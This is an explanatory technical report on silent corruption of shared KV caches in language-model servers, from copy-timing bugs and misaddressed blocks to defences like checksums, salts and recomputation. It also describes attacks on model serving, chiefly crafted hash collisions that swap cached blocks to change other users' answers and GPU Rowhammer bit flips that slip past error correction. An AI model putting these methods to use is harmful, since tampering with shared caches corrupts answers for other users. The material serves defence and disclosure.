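*Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (Li, 2026) describes a server at UNSW Sydney that ran two copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on its own GPU. When a conversation moved from one copy to the other, the second copy had to process the whole history again, so Li connected both to a shared 256 GiB cache in the server's main memory. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, this cut the wait for the first token after a move to 0.6 seconds, from 31.7.

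The first answer that relied on the shared cache was garbled, although the server reported success and counted 25,088 tokens as found in the cache. For this model, vLLM packs 49 pages of 32 tokens into each 1,568-token block. LMCache, which moves the blocks, did not recognise this layout and copied the wrong bytes. An existing patch by other developers fixed the problem.

Another failure was much harder to notice. Li gave the model a text of 128,000 tokens and asked for a number hidden in it. The first copy of the model correctly answered 938639. The second copy, which had loaded 127,008 tokens from the shared cache, answered 938624, and gave the same wrong number when it reused its own cache. Li then changed the salt, an extra value used in the labels of cached blocks. The second copy found no matching blocks, so it computed everything from the text and answered correctly. The model and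 the text were the same, so the error must have come from the cached data or its transfer.

The likely cause was a copy that started too early. A GPU puts its tasks into queues called streams. Tasks in one stream run in order, but a task in another stream may not wait for them. LMCache wrote cached numbers to a temporary buffer in one stream and copied the buffer without waiting for that stream to finish. If the copy ran before the write, it contained the buffer's old contents.

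Li reproduced this by delaying the write. In one test, all 1,048,576 bytes of the copy were old. The table shows a larger set of tests with the same buffers.

| How the copy ran | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Original method, write delayed | 0 of 120 |
| Original method, no delay | 120 of 120 |
| Three methods that wait for the write | 720 of 720 |

The original method can therefore pass every test on a lightly loaded machine and fail when the timing changes. These tests show that the code in use could deliver old data, but they don't prove that the early copy caused the wrong number, because Li had no recording of that transfer. After Li switched to a setting that copies in order, the model answered all 264 test requests correctly.

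Another problem affected only speed. The server requested 256 GiB of memory plus 4,096 bytes, which PyTorch, the underlying software, may have rounded up to 512 GiB. The request failed, and the server fell back to slower memory.

Correct answers do not always show that such a system's cache works. In Li's final speed tests, 736 answers matched the expected values exactly, but 448 of them came from later turns of conversations whose history already contained the correct values. The model could have copied those values without using the distant part of the cache, so only the other 288 answers test whether it could still read the original text.

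### Correct blocks in the wrong place

A fault can also leave every cached number intact but make the model read the wrong ones. In the SGLang bug that prompted canarypwn's experiments, a configuration that the program accepted made the cache's addresses point to the wrong locations. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b still solved 75 per cent of the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 85 per cent normally.

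Someone who knows a model's normal score would easily notice a ten-point drop, but without that baseline, 75 per cent could look like the normal score of a mediocre model. Canarypwn quotes Anthropic's account of a similar problem with bugs in its serving software. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and the company's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. Those bugs may not have involved the cache, but any such fault is harder to find when a model copes well with errors.

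Wrong labels can have the same effect as wrong addresses. *Cache Me, Catch You*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, examined ten programs that serve language models or cache their results. Six labelled prefix blocks with fast hash functions that were not designed to prevent deliberate collisions, and the paper lists five of those as vulnerable to them. An attacker could find two texts with the same label, so that a request for one received the other's block. The researchers did this on vLLM with few resources and changed the answers to other requests.

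Such a match would almost never happen by chance. Among 50,000 blocks with 64-bit labels, the probability that any two match by accident is less than one in ten billion. Images could more easily match without an attacker, because vLLM identified them by their pixel values and ignored their dimensions. For example, a plain white image of 100 by 200 pixels would have matched one of 200 by 100.

vLLM and AIBrix, another of the affected programs, now let operators add a secret random number to the labels, which takes no extra computing time. Servers that share a cache must all use the same number. vLLM now also includes an image's dimensions in its label. Wu and colleagues put the cost of vLLM's switch to SHA-256 at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or about a millisecond for the average continuing conversation in Alibaba's logs.

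### Can another program flip the bits?

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. When a program rapidly rereads the same rows, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. It matters most on shared GPUs, where one customer's program may run next to another's.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more bit flips than earlier attacks on GPUs. They tested four NVIDIA workstation GPUs that use GDDR6 memory, with error correction switched off for the counts below. The third column gives the number of flips expected in a 2.25 MiB block of Qwen3-8B's cache if flips are spread evenly. The last column counts pairs of flips within the same 16 bytes in the four memory banks tested on each GPU.

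| GPU | Flips per GB | Flips per cached block | Pairs within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 160 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 165 | 15 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 252 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 830 | 306 |

The first attack of this kind on an A6000 produced only 16 flips per GB, so fewer than one block in 25 would have contained a cell it could flip. On these four GPUs, almost every block would now contain many such cells. An attacker would still have to access the memory rows next to the right block, and each vulnerable cell tends to flip in only one direction.

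Most large language models run on other hardware. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which large data-centre GPUs use, or on those with GDDR6X or newer models with GDDR6. Yamamoto and Matsuura add that nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on the A10 and L4, two data-centre GPUs with GDDR6. This does not prove that such GPUs are immune, because improved attacks raised the number of flips found on GDDR6 several thousandfold in about a year.

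### What error-correcting memory misses

Error-correcting memory on these GPUs appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data (eight BF16 numbers), and can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte group. The A6000 had about 57,000 flips in the four banks tested without error correction, and the 53 pairs account for 106 of them. Error correction would therefore have repaired more than 99.8 per cent of the flips.

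Lin and colleagues then switched error correction on and attacked the same GPU for about a day per bank. The attack caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. With only one undetected error out of 95, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 6 per cent.

The silent error began with three bit flips in one group. Together they looked like a single flip elsewhere, so the hardware flipped a fourth bit and counted the error as corrected. An operator who looked only for uncorrected errors would have missed it. A sudden rise in corrected errors would be a useful warning, although Lin and colleagues found the counter stops working properly after a few thousand errors.

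When one of these GPUs detects an error that it cannot repair, it stops every running program and needs a reset, which also clears the cache. Programs can keep reading the wrong data for up to 10 milliseconds before this happens. That is probably too short to matter much for a cached value, because Qwen3-8B took about 73 milliseconds per token in one of Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, so the GPU would usually stop before the model finished the next token. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine the shutdown to the affected program.

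Error correction on these workstation GPUs uses 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. Some cloud customers cannot turn it on, as was the case for Lin and colleagues with three of their GPUs.

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Its main recommendations, as summarised by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, are that operators enable error correction, restrict which parts of the host computer's memory the GPU can reach, and watch for unusual errors and resets. Error correction alone is not a complete defence. Restricting the GPU's access to host memory protects the rest of the computer but not cached blocks, which are in the GPU's own memory.

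### A security report that vLLM declined

On 8 April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura told vLLM's maintainers about the risk to shared prefix blocks and offered a patch. The maintainers declined the patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

The researchers reply in their second paper that an attack needs three conditions: GDDR6 memory, customers who share a GPU without hardware separation, and flips that go undetected. All three can hold on the RTX A6000 and A4000, which cloud providers offer with error correction off. An attacker would then have to find out whether the target prompt is in the cache, flip a suitable bit, and get that flip into a long-lived shared block. Other researchers have demonstrated the first step, and the second for some bits, but not the third.

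Yamamoto and Matsuura also raised their severity estimate from 1.8 to 5.3 on a standard 0-to-10 scale. Most of the increase comes from the possibility that a flip in a high exponent bit makes every answer incoherent, which an operator would notice. Silent flips alone would score 2.5. The maintainers' judgement therefore seems reasonable for hardware attacks today, particularly on servers with HBM. But there is a case for checking cached blocks even without attackers, because faults like the ones Li found can also leave wrong numbers in a cache.

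### Checking the stored block

The patch that vLLM declined adds a checksum to each shared block. After the server fills a block, it computes a SHA-256 hash of the cached keys and values and stores the hash. Each time a new request is about to reuse the block, the server computes the hash again. If the hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the text. Unlike vLLM's ordinary block labels, this hash covers the cached keys and values.

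Yamamoto and Matsuura tested the checksum with 120 bit flips at four bit positions, and it caught all of them. Any good hash changes when a single bit of its input does, so the test mainly shows that the roughly 100 lines of new code work. The checksum raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure.

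Checking could take much longer on an ordinary server. The tests used a computer whose processor and GPU share one memory, and handled one request at a time. Most servers would first have to copy the data from the GPU to the main processor. If copying and hashing together ran at 2 GB per second, checking the six blocks in these experiments, about 14 MB, would take 7 milliseconds, and checking an agent's 13 GB of cached instructions would take 6.5 seconds per request. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest computing the hash on the GPU instead, and a faster hash function would also work.

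A bit can still flip between the check and the moment the model reads the block. The server checks again before the next batch, so such a flip affects only one batch. A hardware fault that corrupts the block during prefill is more serious, because the server computes the first hash from the wrong numbers and every later check passes.

A hash check would have exposed the old data in Li's early copy on arrival only if the server had computed the first hash from the original numbers on the sending GPU, rather than from the copy in main memory. A block that belongs to another text would also pass the check, because its numbers match its own hash.

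### Limiting how far the damage reaches

Cache salts, which Li used for diagnosis, normally separate customers. If each customer group has its own salt, two groups never share a block, even when their prompts are identical, so a damaged block affects only one group.

However, salts require the server to compute and store a separate copy for each group. With 1,000 groups and 14 MB per copy, a short system prompt takes up 14 GB. Salts also don't reduce the expected harm from random faults. A fault is 1,000 times as likely to hit one of the copies, but each copy serves a thousandth of the requests, so the average number of wrong answers stays the same. Salts do limit the harm in the worst case, including an attack on one particular block.

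Yamamoto and Matsuura also suggest recomputing shared blocks after a fixed time. If a server handling five requests per second replaced its blocks every minute, a damaged block could reach at most 300 requests. On reasoning questions, a silent flip made 3.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct answers wrong. At that rate, about 11 of the 300 answers would be wrong if all of them would otherwise have been correct. Recomputing a 100-token system prompt once a minute takes almost no time, but Li's model took 32 seconds to process an input of 128,000 tokens.

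Recomputing the cache also removes errors that a checksum wouldn't detect, such as those made during prefill. It doesn't help if the software makes the same mistake every time.

### Checking the calculation

Other methods look for errors while the model computes. Huang and colleagues tested several of them on the three models from their fault-injection study.

One method checks matrix multiplications for faults by computing the same sum in two ways. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the model multiplies each by the weights (2, 1). The results are 4 and 10, which add up to 14. Adding the vectors first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the same weights also gives 14. If a fault turns the 10 into 26, the first sum becomes 30 and no longer matches the second.

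Huang and colleagues applied this check only to the layers where faults do the most harm, such as the one in which the perceptron compresses its vector. This prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss, depending on the model and task. The protected layers do 31 to 32 per cent of the matrix arithmetic, so the researchers estimate that checking them takes about a third as much computation as checking every layer. They based this estimate on operation counts and did not measure running time. Because real calculations involve rounding, the check has to allow small differences and may miss small errors.

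In this form, the check cannot detect a wrong weight or a wrong cached number. If the first weight in the example changes from 2 to 3, the results become 5 and 13, which sum to 18. The second calculation uses the same wrong weight and also gives 18. A checksum computed from the weights before the fault would reveal the change, and cached keys and values would need one too.

Another method generates the first token of the answer twice and compares the two. If they differ, the server discards the result and starts again. This detected 82.2 per cent of the faults in prefill and first-token generation that lowered accuracy, and increased the wait for the first token by 3.37 per cent. Both attempts read the same cache, so they will usually produce the same token if a cached number is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that most of the missed faults were of this kind.

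The table compares the three checks. It follows from how they work, and only some of the combinations have experimental results.

| Fault | Checksum on the cached block | Checksum on matrix products | First token generated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in a stored block | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong calculation while filling the cache | No | Yes, in protected layers | Only if the two tokens differ |
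| Wrong calculation of the first token | No | Yes, in protected layers | Yes, if the token changes |
| Old data from an early copy | Only with a hash from before the copy | No | No |
| Block from another text | No | No | No |

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the calculation itself more robust by using 8-bit integers in the perceptron's compression step. With a fault at the first token, the change raised Phi's accuracy on the ARC science questions from 81.76 to 83.01 per cent. Without a fault, it lowered accuracy from 85.20 to 84.39 per cent. The change would therefore improve average accuracy on ARC only if more than 39 per cent of requests had such a fault. The threshold is 31 per cent on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, and hardware with either fault rate would be unusable for other reasons.

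### How protecting weights and prompts differs

Weights are easier to check than the cache because they don't change. An operator can compute a checksum from the original file and compare it with a checksum of the weights in memory at any time. At the same 2 GB per second, checking Qwen3-8B's 16 GB would take 8 seconds. With hourly checks, a damaged weight could affect answers for up to an hour before the operator detects it and reloads a clean copy.

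The server computes a cached block as it runs and may discard it a minute later, so there is no original file to check it against. The only independent reference is the text, from which the model can recompute the block.

The server can compare a shared system prompt with an approved version using very little computation, but a customer's own message has no approved version. If someone writes "rest" for "reset", a checksum can't detect the mistake, because the server stored the message exactly as it was written. Software could suggest a correction, but it might also change a correct product name or line of code.

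The prompt can also make a model less sensitive to faults elsewhere. Huang and colleagues injected calculation faults at the first token and tested whether adding solved examples before the ARC questions helped. With the examples, Phi's accuracy under faults rose from 78.46 to 81.76 per cent, while its accuracy without faults barely changed. Perhaps the examples make the expected answer clearer and so widen the margin between the top two tokens. Too many examples can lower accuracy, and each one takes up more cache.

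### Can the answers or the model reveal the damage?

A program that checks for repetition or nonsense can catch a collapse but will miss nearly all the silent changes, including Li's wrong number.

An operator could instead send the same test questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. This works badly on a busy server, because the test questions run alongside different customer requests each time, which can itself change the answers. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, a different batch changed 11 per cent of programming answers, and a flip changed 13 per cent. It would take about 4,000 test questions in each condition to tell those rates apart. The operator could avoid this problem by always running the same questions in the same batch, but the questions would also have to use the damaged shared block.

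Another possible check is to ask the model whether its cache is damaged. In the experiment on dropout and noise described earlier, models could recognise that someone had disturbed their activations during one sentence. But that disturbance affected every token of the sentence in every layer, whereas a bit flip changes a single cached number. The model would also be reading the damaged block while checking itself. The noise experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a model could notice a single flip, though this is easy to test, for instance by asking the same question with a clean and a damaged block.

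Silent flips did almost all their harm on questions that Qwen3-8B sometimes got wrong even without a fault. Disagreement between sampled answers therefore doesn't show whether the cache is damaged, though it is a better warning that an answer is wrong.

To find the cause, the operator can rerun the request with a new salt, as Li did. If the question has one definite answer, such as a number in the text, a different result is strong evidence that the cache is at fault. If the answer is a long explanation, ordinary rounding could change the result, so comparing the old block with the recomputed one is more informative. A flip in the top mantissa bit would stand out in that comparison because it changes a number by 25 to 50 per cent, but a flip in the lowest bit could be lost among the rounding differences, and only a checksum from before the fault would reveal it.
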